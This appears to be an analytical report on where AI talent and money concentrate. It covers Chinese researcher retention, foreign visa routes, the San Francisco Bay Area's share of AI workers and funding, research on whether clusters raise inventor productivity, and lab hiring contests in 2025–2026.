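Sheehan and Zhuang tracked 100 Chinese researchers who were at American institutions when NeurIPS accepted their work in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

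This is about the normal rate. Sheehan and Zhuang note that around 90% of Chinese students who came to America for doctorates have historically stayed for the long term. The rate is lower for foreign science and engineering graduates as a whole. Jauregui-Volpe reports in *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering* that of 44,450 temporary visa holders who graduated between 2017 and 2019, 32,650 (73%) were still in the country in 2023.

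A few returnees can still matter a great deal. Of the ten, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at technology giants and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, returned to China after earning a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download.

Chinese companies are trying to attract more of them. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes the recruiting stands that Ant Group, Taobao and the video company Kuaishou had at NeurIPS in 2025. A doctoral student in Texas estimated that 30% of the AI researchers they knew went back. Departments report far fewer. The Computing Research Association could locate the first jobs of 1,472 people who earned computing doctorates in the United States in 2025. Of these, 93% took jobs in the United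 States and 23 people took jobs in China. Departments had lost track of another 621 graduates, who are more likely to have gone abroad, so the true share that stayed is probably lower than 93%.

DeepSeek, China's best-known AI lab, relies less on returnees than one might expect, which shows that China can now train much of a leading lab's staff by itself. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, by Johnston and Zegart, finds that more than half of the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers have never worked or studied at a university outside China. Eighty had some American affiliation. Most of those 80 are now in China, but this is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in America generally, because a group of DeepSeek researchers is bound to include many who went home.

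### Fewer new students

The effects of the new limits are more likely to appear first among students, who can choose another country more easily than someone with a job and a family in California. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, foreign enrolment in science and engineering fell by 9% between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the number of master's students from India fell by 24%. Interface reports steeper falls in arrivals over a year, with 46% fewer students from India and 26% fewer from China.

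Doctoral students matter most to the labs' research teams. New enrolments in computer science doctorates fell by 15% in 2025 at the 63 departments that the Computing Research Association tracks over time. But new enrolments in computer science bachelor's degrees, where most students are American, also fell by 12.9%, so visas can't be the only cause.

Foreign applications for computing doctorates at these departments rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, so a shortage of foreign applicants wasn't the reason either. All the departments in the survey together made about one offer for every eight applications, and could have filled their places several times over. Research budgets pay for most doctoral students, and cuts to them probably did more than any visa rule to reduce the number of places in 2025. Students from abroad still took 70% of the places for which departments knew the student's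 status.

Most of those students applied in late 2024, before Trump took office. The next group applied after a year of visa disputes. International applications for autumn 2026 fell at both master's and doctoral level, and universities made fewer offers, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026). This is the clearest sign so far that the limits are changing who comes. But these figures cover all subjects, and computing departments with eight applicants per offer can lose many applicants and still fill their places, so the quality of their applicants may fall first.

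### What other countries offer

Several governments have tried to attract researchers who might otherwise have gone to America. Their main routes differ in whether the applicant needs a job first:

| Route | Who can use it | Job offer | Uptake, all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Global Talent visa | Leading or promising people in research, technology and the arts | No | Roughly 4,000 in the year to June 2025 |
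| Canada's permit for H-1B holders | Anyone with an H-1B, in July 2023 | No | 10,000 places, filled within two days |
| EU Blue Card | Graduates, and some experienced technology workers, with well-paid jobs | Yes | About 78,000 in 2024, most of them in Germany |
| China's K visa | Young science and technology graduates | No | Too early to tell |

Britain's Global Talent visa is the closest match to the O-1A. Applicants need a major prize or the approval of an expert body such as the Royal Society, and can then work for anyone or start a company. One version is for people who show promise but aren't yet leaders, which would suit Rafael, the undergraduate with one paper, better than the American test does. Meera has an easier way into London. Britain offers another visa, with no job offer required, to recent graduates of about 100 leading foreign universities, and it lasts three years for those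 with doctorates.

Canada's 2023 offer of open work permits showed that many H-1B workers wanted an alternative two years before the $100,000 charge. But applying cost little, and many people probably wanted the permit as insurance. In November 2025 Canada promised a faster route for H-1B holders and C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers. It has also been cutting its overall immigration targets, so it is now more selective than it was.

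The European Union launched Choose Europe for Science in May 2025, with €500 million over three years. That is little more than twice the $250 million package that Meta reportedly offered a single researcher. The programme may attract academics who have lost American grants, but it won't compete with the labs for their staff.

Europe's main difficulty seems to be a shortage of places to train the largest models, rather than visas. France issued 7.9% fewer long-term talent visas in 2025 than the year before, and 15.9% fewer for salaried workers, according to Interface, even though the government had relaxed a tax on hiring from outside the EU. The Carnegie Endowment finds that Europe has become slightly more attractive to leading researchers since 2022 but keeps only 60% of those it trains, compared with 77% in South Korea and 89% in the United States.

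China has had the least success in attracting foreign researchers, despite generous grants and the K visa, which it introduced in October 2025. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes its difficulties. According to the Carnegie figures, for every American-trained researcher working in China in 2025, there were 30 Chinese-trained ones in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. The figures also imply that roughly 19 in 20 of the leading researchers in China took their first degree there, whereas two-thirds of those in the United States took theirs abroad. China's rise therefore depends on persuading its own graduates to stay, which the K visa does not help with.

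### What began before 2025

American pressure on Chinese scientists goes back to 2018, when the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to several failed prosecutions of academics. Departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75% afterwards, according to Interface. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the government.

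The visa restrictions that Ma and Yang blame for keeping Chinese graduates at home also predate the current dispute. The rule they cite bars graduate students with ties to Chinese institutions that support the military. It dates from June 2020, in Trump's first term, and Biden kept it.

China has been drawing its scientists home for even longer. A Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars in all fields found that the number of Chinese scientists moving home each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*. Chinese universities and companies were hiring throughout that period, and by 2025 a graduate could work on leading models in Beijing or Hangzhou. Most of China's pull would remain even if Congress repealed every limit introduced since September 2025.

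The fall in applications for autumn 2026 and part of the drop in lottery entries are the changes that best fit the new limits. Neither has had time to affect the labs' research teams much. Doctoral students who didn't come in autumn 2026 will be missing from the labs' job applicants in about 2031 or 2032.

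## How much of AI is in the San Francisco Bay Area

Most people who work on AI live outside the San Francisco Bay Area, which has about one in eight of the AI workers in the United States and Canada. But startups there raise at least half of American venture money for AI and account for about nine-tenths of the value of the world's private generative-AI companies.

| Measure | Bay Area's share | Compared with | Date |
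|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with AI skills | 13% | United States and Canada | June 2026 |
| Adverts for AI jobs | 13% | United States | 2024 |
| First funding rounds of startups, all industries | about 33% | United States | 2025 |
| AI venture money, Carta's customers only | 51.5% | United States | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| AI venture money, including the largest rounds | 80% | United States | since 2020 |
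| Value of private generative-AI companies worth over $1 billion | 91% | World | end of 2025 |
| Head offices of nine well-known labs | four or five of nine | World | December 2026 |

### Workers

The 13% comes from *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026), by the property company CBRE. In June 2026 the Bay Area had 98,699 of the 751,000 workers with AI skills in the United States and Canada. The New York area came second with 67,949 and Seattle third with 41,591. CBRE used LinkedIn data and included people in technology jobs in every industry, so someone who builds fraud detectors for a New York bank counts as much as a researcher at OpenAI.

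The Bay Area has about 15% of American AI workers, slightly more than its share when Canada is included. According to CBRE's *Scoring Tech Talent 2026* (2026), the Bay Area, New York, Seattle and Washington, DC, together have 37% of American AI workers, which implies a national total of about 653,000.

The Bay Area's share has probably fallen over the past year, even though it added more than 20,000 AI workers. The total for the two countries grew by 45%, so the Bay Area would have had to add about 30,600 to keep its share. Atlanta, Philadelphia, Dallas, Washington and Chicago all grew by at least 45%. Some of this growth probably comes from people who kept the same job and added AI to their profiles.

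The Bay Area's share also rises as the definition of an AI worker narrows. CSET used to count everyone in a broad set of AI-related occupations as an AI worker. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita calculate that this method would now count nearly 28 million Americans, or about one worker in six, compared with the 519,000 who develop AI systems. The Bay Area's share of such a large group couldn't be far above its share of all American workers, which is a few per cent.

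SignalFire's *SF is back, and the data shows tech never really left* (2024) covers a much narrower group, engineers at the ten most valuable public technology companies and at startups with leading investors. About 35% of those in AI jobs lived in the Bay Area. The share is presumably higher among researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco.

### Job adverts and city boundaries

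*Mapping the AI economy*, published by the research institute Brookings in July 2025, scored 195 American metropolitan areas on 14 measures of AI talent, innovation and use by businesses, and sorted them into six groups. Only San Francisco and San Jose, the two halves of the Bay Area, are in the top group, "Superstars". Another 28 areas are "Star Hubs".

These 30 areas had 67% of AI job adverts in 2024, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named 'AI Star Hub' in Brookings Report*. The Bay Area had 13%, so the 28 hubs had about 54%, or just under 2% each on average. Brookings found that generative AI was beginning to spread this work to more places, but only modestly.

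Whether New York ranks ahead of San Francisco in AI often depends on where the boundary is drawn. Axios (2025) reported that in January 2025 New York had nearly 2,000 adverts for jobs requiring AI skills, followed by Seattle, San Jose and then San Francisco with 1,188. San Jose and San Francisco together had more than 2,376, which would have put the Bay Area first.

MobiusEngine's *AI jobs crowd. Care jobs spread* (2026) puts 12.1% of American AI jobs open on 29 October 2026 in New York and 8.4% in San Francisco. MobiusEngine, a jobs site, counted by city, so its San Francisco figure leaves out jobs at Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park. The site could locate only the 65% of AI jobs whose adverts named a city.

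### Venture money

Startups headquartered in the Bay Area raised 51.5% of the AI venture money that Carta recorded between July 2025 and June 2026, according to SaaStr, a site for founders of software companies. Carta's figures cover only startups that use its software to track who owns their shares. New York's startups raised 16% of the money, Boston's 8.3%, and those in Austin and Los Angeles 4.3% each.

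The Bay Area has 13% of the AI workers and half of the venture money partly because venture capitalists invest only in startups. A Microsoft engineer near Seattle or a JPMorgan engineer in New York adds to the local AI workforce but brings in no venture money.

A few companies also raise very large sums. Suppose there are 100 AI startups, 13 of them in the Bay Area, and each raises $10 million. The Bay Area then has 13% of the startups and 13% of the money. If one of its startups raises $800 million instead, the region's share of the money rises to 51%, while its share of startups stays at 13%.

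Carta's figure probably leaves out most of the largest rounds. Four companies raised $188 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Crunchbase data in Digital Applied's *AI Venture Funding 2026* (2026). Carta recorded only $124 billion for startups in every industry over a full year that included those months. Another data company, Dealroom, put the Bay Area's 2025 total at $154 billion, according to Walker's *Bay Area Startups Raised 154 Billion in 2025 Alone* (2026), while Carta's total was $39.92 billion, according to Dowd's *Ranking the top startup ecosystems of 2025* (2026).

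The Bay Area's share is even higher when the largest rounds are included. CBRE estimates from PitchBook data that the region has attracted 80% of American AI venture money since 2020. The 51.5% and 80% figures cover different periods, but giant rounds for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic probably explain most of the gap.

The Bay Area's share is lower when counted in deals instead of dollars. It had about 33% of American seed rounds in 2025, according to Crunchbase figures reposted by CryptoRank, but received nearly half of the seed money, according to BPM's *Why the Bay Area Still Attracts the World's Growth Companies*. A seed round is usually a startup's first substantial investment, so the share of rounds is a fair guide to where new companies start, though it covers all industries.

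Large rounds affect where funding goes even at the seed stage. The four leading metropolitan areas accounted for 57% of American seed deals in 2025. Excluding rounds of $10 million or more, they received about 61% of the seed money, close to their share of deals.

Large rounds also make smaller cities' shares fluctuate. Boston's startups raised between 3% and 4% of the AI funding in Carta's data in 2025, but 8.3% in the year to June 2026. Because the two periods share six months, a few big rounds in early 2026 are a more likely explanation than a doubling of Boston's AI industry. The Bay Area's share was steadier, at 53.4% in 2025 and 51.5% in the later period.

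Investors outside the Bay Area are just as keen on AI. It accounted for 57% of the money that software startups raised in Seattle and 56% in the Bay Area, according to Walker's *VCs Outside of SF Are Also Deeply In Love With AI*, though Seattle has far less venture money to invest.

### Company value

*Unicorn Market Cap 2026* (Gil, 2026) analyzes the 97 private companies that were worth at least $1 billion and earned most of their revenue from generative AI. Companies within about an hour of San Francisco had 91% of the group's total value at the end of 2025, and no other city had more than 2%. Gil, who invests in startups, warns that some of the valuations were out of date.

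OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of that value. By Gil's figures, the 97 companies were worth roughly $1.3 trillion, including OpenAI at $500 billion. Anthropic's value rose by about $334 billion in 2025. Even without these two companies, the Bay Area would have almost three-quarters of the remaining value.

The choice of companies matters as much. Gil leaves out ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, because generative AI isn't its main source of revenue, but PitchBook's *Q1 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker* (2026) counts it as an AI company. Adding ByteDance to Gil's list at $300 billion would cut the Bay Area's share from 91% to about 74%.

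The list also leaves out publicly traded companies, such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so any similar list for the end of this year will exclude it. Removing it from the 2025 figures would lower the Bay Area's share to about 88%, although the company is still in San Francisco.

### Where the labs have their head offices

Four or five of nine well-known AI labs have their main offices in the Bay Area. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI do, and Google DeepMind could be counted under either London or Mountain View. The other four labs are Microsoft, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Nobody keeps an official list of AI labs, so this is a hand count.

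The other four are Microsoft near Seattle, Mistral in Paris, DeepSeek in Hangzhou and Moonshot in Beijing. Adding Amazon, Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and MiniMax, which all train their own models, would make the Bay Area's share four or five of 14. That share depends heavily on how many Chinese companies are on the list. Counting head offices also gives Mistral the same weight as OpenAI, which is far larger.

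### The pandemic and the return

The Bay Area's share of American technology was slipping before the pandemic. The proportion of Y Combinator's startups based there had been falling since 2013, and the region's share of startup engineers had also long been declining, according to SignalFire's 2024 analysis. Remote work sped up the decline in 2020 and 2021. Some prominent investors moved to Miami or Los Angeles, Elon Musk moved Tesla's head office to Austin, and many people gave up on San Francisco as a technology center.

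The Bay Area's share of startup staff and founders fell less than the stories suggested. Among Bay Area startups backed by leading investors, the share of staff living in the region fell from about 56% in 2019 to 52%. The region's share of founders backed by such investors fell from 13% to 12% after 2021. Y Combinator's figures changed more, but most of the startups that went elsewhere were outside the United States, so other American cities gained little.

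The return began in 2022, and AI drove much of it. More than half of the companies in Y Combinator's Winter 2023 group were in the Bay Area, the highest share since 2014, and AI startups made up 36% of the group. By then the region had 26% of all early funding rounds led by top investors, and 38% of those in AI. SignalFire wrote partly to rebut talk of San Francisco's death, but it also found that among technology workers who changed jobs, more were still leaving the region than moving to it. It found too that startup employment had grown by over 40% since 2019 in both New York and Austin, compared with just under 20% in the Bay Area.

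AI came back more strongly than the rest of the technology industry. Estrada (2026) reports in *New York added 30,640 tech workers in 3 years, surpassing San Francisco* that the Bay Area lost 23,900 technology workers between 2022 and 2025, leaving 375,730, while New York gained 30,640 and reached 394,300. New York led for the first time in the 13 years of CBRE's survey. Over a similar period, AI jobs rose from 20% to 57% of technology job adverts in the Bay Area.

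The region's lead in AI also predates the current boom. In 2023, 35 of the 43 American companies on the Forbes list of 50 promising AI companies were in California, 20 of them in San Francisco, according to Axios' *AI boom's big winners are all in four states* (2023).

### New York, Seattle and London

New York is second to the Bay Area in AI workers and AI venture money, and its AI industry is closely tied to finance. About 20% of its AI workers are in financial services, and its startups raised 58.9% of the financial technology funding that Carta recorded, nearly three times the Bay Area's share.

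Seattle seems to have many AI workers but little venture money. Interface estimates that it has 2.81 AI researchers and engineers per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with 3.34 in San Francisco. But many of them work for Microsoft and Amazon, which pay for AI out of their own profits. Seattle's startups raised only 3.1% of the venture money raised by startups on Carta in 2025.

London's generative-AI startups are together worth far less than the Bay Area's. According to Gil, London and New York have both overtaken Beijing in total startup value, excluding ByteDance and two other giants. Such figures exclude London's Google DeepMind because Google owns it.

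### Beijing and Hangzhou

Chinese cities are hard to compare with American ones because few Chinese workers use the professional networks that supply most of the data. According to research cited by Interface, Beijing and Shanghai each have more than 500,000 technology workers. The Bay Area has 375,730. These figures cover all technology jobs, and the definitions may differ. Beijing also has Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance, and Peking and Tsinghua universities, which have the most leading researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's count.

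Hangzhou matters a great deal to AI but hardly appears in the statistics. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are both based there. The 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers equal less than 0.4% of the Bay Area's AI workforce as CBRE defines it. Counts of venture money would also have missed DeepSeek, because it developed inside a hedge fund without venture investors.

### Why Bengaluru sometimes comes first

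By Interface's widest definition, Bengaluru, India, has the largest AI workforce in the world outside China, with over 207,000 AI professionals, more than twice as many as any American city. An earlier CBRE report, described in Deccan Herald's *B'luru amongst top 12 tech powerhouses globally*, put Bengaluru roughly level with San Francisco and New York.

Most of the people Interface counts are software and data professionals. Bengaluru has very many of them, partly because of its startups and the more than 880 offices where multinational companies do technology work for the rest of the business. A programmer at one of these offices who uses simple statistical methods can count as an AI professional without training a neural network.

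India has the most of these professionals among the 31 countries, nearly all of them rich, compared in Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025). But it ranks last for researchers and engineers who work on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models. The United States has the most of these specialists.

That doesn't prove that Bengaluru has fewer deep-learning specialists than San Francisco, because Bengaluru has so many AI professionals in total. On Interface's figures, about 14% of San Francisco's AI professionals are deep-learning specialists. If Bengaluru has twice as many AI professionals as any American city, no American city has more than 103,000. A city with that many would have about 14,500 specialists at San Francisco's rate, and Bengaluru would match it if only 7% of its AI professionals were specialists.

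Pay suggests that much of the work is different. Interface cites a median salary of $12,000 a year for software professionals in Bengaluru's state, Karnataka, compared with $131,450 in the United States. Living costs and local wages explain part of the gap, so it doesn't show how many people in Bengaluru could do a lab researcher's job. But the lower pay helps explain why companies send so much routine software work there, and why a count that includes such work puts Bengaluru ahead.

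## What clustering in one region does to AI research

AI companies keep opening in the Bay Area although homes, offices and engineers cost more there than almost anywhere else in the United States. Being close together helps them hire and raise money, but whether it gives their researchers better ideas is much less certain. Economists have good evidence that inventors do better work alongside other inventors at the same company. They disagree about how much inventors gain from those at nearby companies, and nobody seems to have tested this effect at AI labs.

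### Why AI companies gather in one place

A startup that wants someone who has trained a model on thousands of chips can find candidates within an hour's drive of San Francisco. Those candidates also risk less by accepting an offer, because if the startup fails they can find another job without moving. Many of them would refuse the same offer in a city with only one such employer.

A larger pool of workers also allows better matches between people and jobs. If a lab needs an expert in making models respond faster and its city has five, it may have to settle for someone who has only used a different kind of chip. In a city with 200, it can probably find someone who has already solved nearly the same problem.

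Ideas also spread when people meet. The economist Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that in an industrial district the mysteries of a trade are "as it were in the air". Silicon Valley's chip engineers used to swap stories after work at bars such as the Wagon Wheel. *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters* (Giroud, Liu and Mueller, 2024) cites a study by Atkin, Chen and Popov, who used smartphone location data to detect meetings between people from different Silicon Valley companies and found that the companies then cited each other's patents significantly more. An engineer who hears that an approach failed at another company can save months of work, even without seeing its code.

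Investors like to be near the companies they fund, since they often sit on the boards and introduce founders to recruits and customers. Bay Area startups raise at least half of American venture money for AI, so a founder who moves there has more investors to ask. According to Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention generative AI jobs will continue to cluster*, digital markets tend to have a few big winners, whose home cities grow with them.

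These advantages reinforce one another, which favours the region that started first. The Bay Area's lead in computing goes back to the chip companies of the late 1950s, according to the newsletter article *AI Hubs Are Few and Far Between*. A founder today can sensibly choose San Francisco just because other founders did, even if another city would have served them all just as well.

### California's rule on non-competes

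A non-compete agreement bars someone who leaves a company from working for a rival, usually for several months. California has refused to enforce these agreements against ordinary employees since 1872, and since 2024 its law has explicitly covered agreements signed in other states. A researcher can therefore leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic within days.

Massachusetts, by contrast, lets companies hold many professionals to non-competes for up to a year, and British courts enforce them if the terms are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had paid some departing staff in Britain not to work for up to a year so that they couldn't join a competitor. Much of what an AI researcher knows goes out of date in that time.

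The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook Boston's technology industry. In his account, engineers could change jobs freely and take their knowledge with them. But many of Boston's companies made minicomputers, which personal computers replaced, so the law can't explain the whole difference. Defenders of non-competes also argue that companies have more reason to train people who can't soon leave for a rival.

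California lets people move between employers but still protects trade secrets, so they can't bring their old employer's files. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing the company, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates.

### Do inventors do better work in a cluster?

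The best-known evidence that clusters make people more productive comes from *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021), which followed 109,846 American inventors through patents filed between 1971 and 2007. It defines a cluster as the inventors in one field in one city, such as computer scientists in Seattle.

Moretti compared the same inventors at times when their clusters were larger and smaller, and found that they filed more patents when the cluster was larger. Comparing different inventors in large and small clusters would mislead, because talented people may move to the large ones. The elasticity was 0.0676, which means that if a cluster grows from size S₁ to size S₂, the number of patents each inventor files changes by a factor of (S₂/S₁)^0.0676. An inventor in a cluster that is 10% larger files about 0.65% more patents, and one who moves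 from a cluster of 1,000 people to one of 10,000 files about 17% more.

This could still be a coincidence of timing. An inventor might move to a large cluster just as their career takes off, or a local subsidy might both attract inventors and help them patent. Moretti ran two further tests to rule out these explanations, but Wiebe (2026) found serious errors in both. Wiebe's comment has the same title as Moretti's paper and appeared in the same journal, the American Economic Review, in its July issue.

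One test compared inventors before and after they moved, but didn't use the resulting change in cluster size. When Wiebe did use it, moving to a larger cluster had no detectable effect. But the patent data sometimes record moves that never happened, which could hide a real effect.

The other test predicted a cluster's growth from changes in how many inventors its companies employed in other cities, since a local subsidy wouldn't affect those. Moretti's program should have subtracted last year's number from this year's for the same city, but the data weren't sorted by city, so it sometimes subtracted one city's number from another's. After Wiebe corrected this, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

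Wiebe's blog post *Moretti replication published in AER* lists eight smaller problems. Correcting one makes the link between cluster size and patents much stronger in the largest clusters. Correcting another reverses Moretti's result on quality, so that inventors in larger clusters produce more patents but less-cited ones. Wiebe suggests that big companies in big clusters may file many patents for use in lawsuits. Inventors in larger clusters do file more patents, but Moretti's study no longer gives much reason to think that the cluster is the cause.

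Jin, Kermani and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation Spillovers Within Firms and Within Cities*, offer a different explanation. They linked the patents of more than 500,000 inventors to their employment histories, which let them see people's employers even in years without a patent. They then estimated how an inventor's output, weighted by citations, changes when other companies in the same city have 10% more inventors:

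| What the comparison holds constant | Change in an inventor's output |
|---|---|
| City, field, year and the size of the inventor's company | up 3.3% |
| The same, plus who the inventor is | up 1.3% |
| The same, plus which company employs the inventor | down 0.7%, which is indistinguishable from zero |

Good inventors and good companies tend to be in large cities anyway, so the apparent benefit of the city shrinks when comparisons account for this. But an inventor's output rose by about 2.2% when their own company had 10% more inventors. It fell slightly when the company had more staff of other kinds, which is unfavorable for labs whose sales teams are growing quickly.

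These results come from conference slides, and the team could match only a third of inventors to an employment history. The last row may also understate the city's effect, because holding the company constant hides any benefit the company gets from being able to hire the right people in San Francisco. Jin and colleagues accept that cities may help in this way, through a larger pool of skilled workers and more competition among employers.

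There is also evidence that ideas cross between companies. In *Marshall meets Bartik*, Murata and Nakajima (2026) estimated the effect of leading inventors' arrivals using differences in state income tax, which prompt some of them to move for reasons unrelated to the place they move to. One extra arrival from the top 5% of inventors raised local patenting by 6%. Patenting rose by 4% among local inventors who had never worked for the newcomer's company or shared a patent with the newcomer.

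That 6% estimate can't apply everywhere. The Silicon Valley area received about 22 such inventors a year between 1977 and 2009, and if each had raised patenting by 6%, together they would have more than tripled it every year. The result probably describes smaller places, where one star makes a bigger difference. The study also measures a place's total patents, so some of the rise may come from more people inventing rather than each person inventing more.

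No one has repeated this work for AI researchers, and it would be hard to do with patents because labs keep much of their best work secret and an AI researcher files only about one patent every two and a half years, even after moving to a company. Companies that train one enormous model may differ from the chip and software companies in these data. A lab's staff depend so heavily on its shared computers that working inside the right company probably matters even more for them.

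### The contest for staff in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Meta began the most expensive round of hiring, reportedly offering some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a few more than a billion. New labs struggled to match such offers. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, describe departures from Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. The lab raised about $2 billion in July 2025, and its co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta later that year.

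In January 2026 the Thinking Machines co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI, along with Sam Schoenholz, an early team member. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. The new labs also had fewer chips, no large product and shares that staff couldn't sell soon. In the summer a fourth co-founder, Lilian Weng, also left and, according to Axios, rejoined OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later AI.

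Despite high pay, several of Meta's recruits also soon left, some for OpenAI. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried about people joining for the money rather than the mission. Some researchers want to be paid now because they expect AI to automate more of their work and weaken their bargaining position.

Google DeepMind has lost ground in the same contest for researchers. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, according to Zeki figures that Nolan reports. By the third quarter of 2026 the ratio had fallen to 2 to 1. In 2025 the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. Four of Google's best-known researchers, including its long-time chief scientist Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 to start a company called Discovery Loop.

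These ratios partly measure growth. At a lab that more than doubles every year, most people have only just arrived and are still waiting to receive their shares, so few leave. A ratio of two joiners to each leaver also means that DeepMind is still growing. Zeki describes a net loss of people who work on language models and similar systems, because they made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. At that ratio, however, about 31 of them would join for every 19 who left. DeepMind would lose them overall only if the ratio for the year fell below about 1.2 to 1.

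### Do these moves spread knowledge or only raise pay?

Suppose a researcher earns $2 million a year at one lab and a rival offers $4 million for the same work. If nothing else changes, the world gets the same research and $2 million a year moves from shareholders to the researcher. Suppose the researcher also knows that a certain training method fails, and the new lab was about to spend $20 million trying it. The move saves the new lab $20 million, and the old lab still knows what it knew before.

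People who move between labs can carry a great deal of know-how without taking a document. This matters more now that labs publish less, because rivals have fewer other ways to learn. But frequent moves also interrupt projects, and a lab that expects people to leave has a reason to tell them less.

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes how people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic brought research on scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. This is the paper's clearest example, but it is weaker than it looks because Jared Kaplan and colleagues had already published that research in 2020, so other labs could read it too. What the founders contributed beyond this was probably practical experience of using the research, which is harder for an outsider to see or measure.

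Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, come closest to measuring the effect of moves. They traced AI workers who changed jobs between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They scored each company by how many AI workers it attracted, giving more weight to workers from companies that also scored highly. Google first used this method to rank web pages by their links.

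Companies with higher scores were worth more the next year, even after Li and colleagues allowed for the size of each company's AI workforce. A rise of one standard deviation in the score went with a 2.3% higher value. In a separate comparison, 136 companies whose rank jumped became about 10% more valuable than similar companies whose rank hadn't. Their revenue also rose, but their profit showed no clear rise.

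That fits the idea that new hires bring useful knowledge, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that a promising company attracts both workers and investors. Li and colleagues say their financial data don't directly capture knowledge transfer. Their sample includes Walmart and JPMorgan but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which were private. They compared the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, but not the Bay Area with the rest of the United States. The evidence that the contest has raised pay at the top is far stronger than the evidence that it has improved research.

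### Are the labs too much alike?

People who work in one place, read the same papers and hire one another may come to share the same mistakes. Mark Muro, who co-wrote Brookings' *The geography of AI* in 2021, told WIRED that concentrating AI in the Bay Area risked "losing diversity, and getting groupthink". A team in San Francisco might, for example, overlook languages that few people there speak, while Sarvam AI in Bengaluru builds models for Indian languages.

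Brookings measured how concentrated AI was by counting things such as papers, patents, job adverts and companies in 384 areas. It didn't measure whether people in the Bay Area think alike.

Fletcher and Khan criticise AI labs' hiring more strongly than their location. They drew a network linking about 60 leading figures in AI with around 40 organisations. OpenAI is at its centre, and many of OpenAI's early researchers came from Google Brain. Fletcher and Khan argue that when a few labs keep hiring one another's staff, they will settle on similar designs, tests and ways of gathering data. They want more people from fields such as psychology and ecology.

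The network shows that AI's leaders know one another, which would be true of most young industries. Because Fletcher and Khan chose people with leading roles at the main labs, the network was bound to contain few outsiders. They also don't compare it with a network from another industry. Early in the paper they hypothesize that labs converge, but later they treat the network as confirming that the field is insular.

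Li and colleagues do compare AI with other work, and their results are less alarming. AI hiring is becoming more concentrated, but the leading group of companies changes faster than in other work, so new companies can still join it. In 2022 the tenth of companies that received the most AI workers took 73% of them, up from 56% in 2010, while the figure for other workers was about 83%. Among American companies, about 73% of those at the centre of the AI network in one year were still there the next, compared with 91% for other workers.

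A more direct test of insularity is to see whose papers researchers cite. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. In industry-funded papers, the share of citations going to other industry-funded papers was about two percentage points above the average for all funding types, which Gnewuch and Ruas call moderate. The tendency to cite papers in the same funding category was even stronger among papers with public funding and those with none.

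Neither study shows whether San Francisco's researchers share blind spots. To find out, someone could ask researchers in different regions to predict which methods will work, and check whether the errors made in the Bay Area are more alike than those made elsewhere. Almost every leading lab now uses transformers, including the Chinese ones, so researchers living near one another can't be the main reason.

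### Rent, and who gets the gains

Clustering raises rents, which take a larger share of income from people who don't earn a lab salary. Suppose a flat in San Francisco costs $1,500 a month ($18,000 a year) more than a similar one in another city. That is about 5% of a researcher's pay at $340,000, but 21% of a junior engineer's at $85,000. Nurses and teachers also pay the higher rent, without gaining much from the cluster. Landlords collect part of what the companies gain by being there.

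Other regions lose workers, tax revenue and new companies. Brookings' *Building AI cities* accepts that clusters bring benefits but says the uneven geography of technology is "not always benign". It adds that jobs in new technologies can stay concentrated for a long time in the places that pioneered them, so a region that was not among them may not catch up by waiting.

If Moretti is right, a government that scattered researchers around the country would reduce how much they invent. If Jin and colleagues are right, a government could persuade a whole company to grow elsewhere with little harm to research, as long as the company kept its inventors together and could still hire. Moving a few researchers to each of 20 cities would be a poor policy on either view.

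### Can labs do leading work elsewhere?

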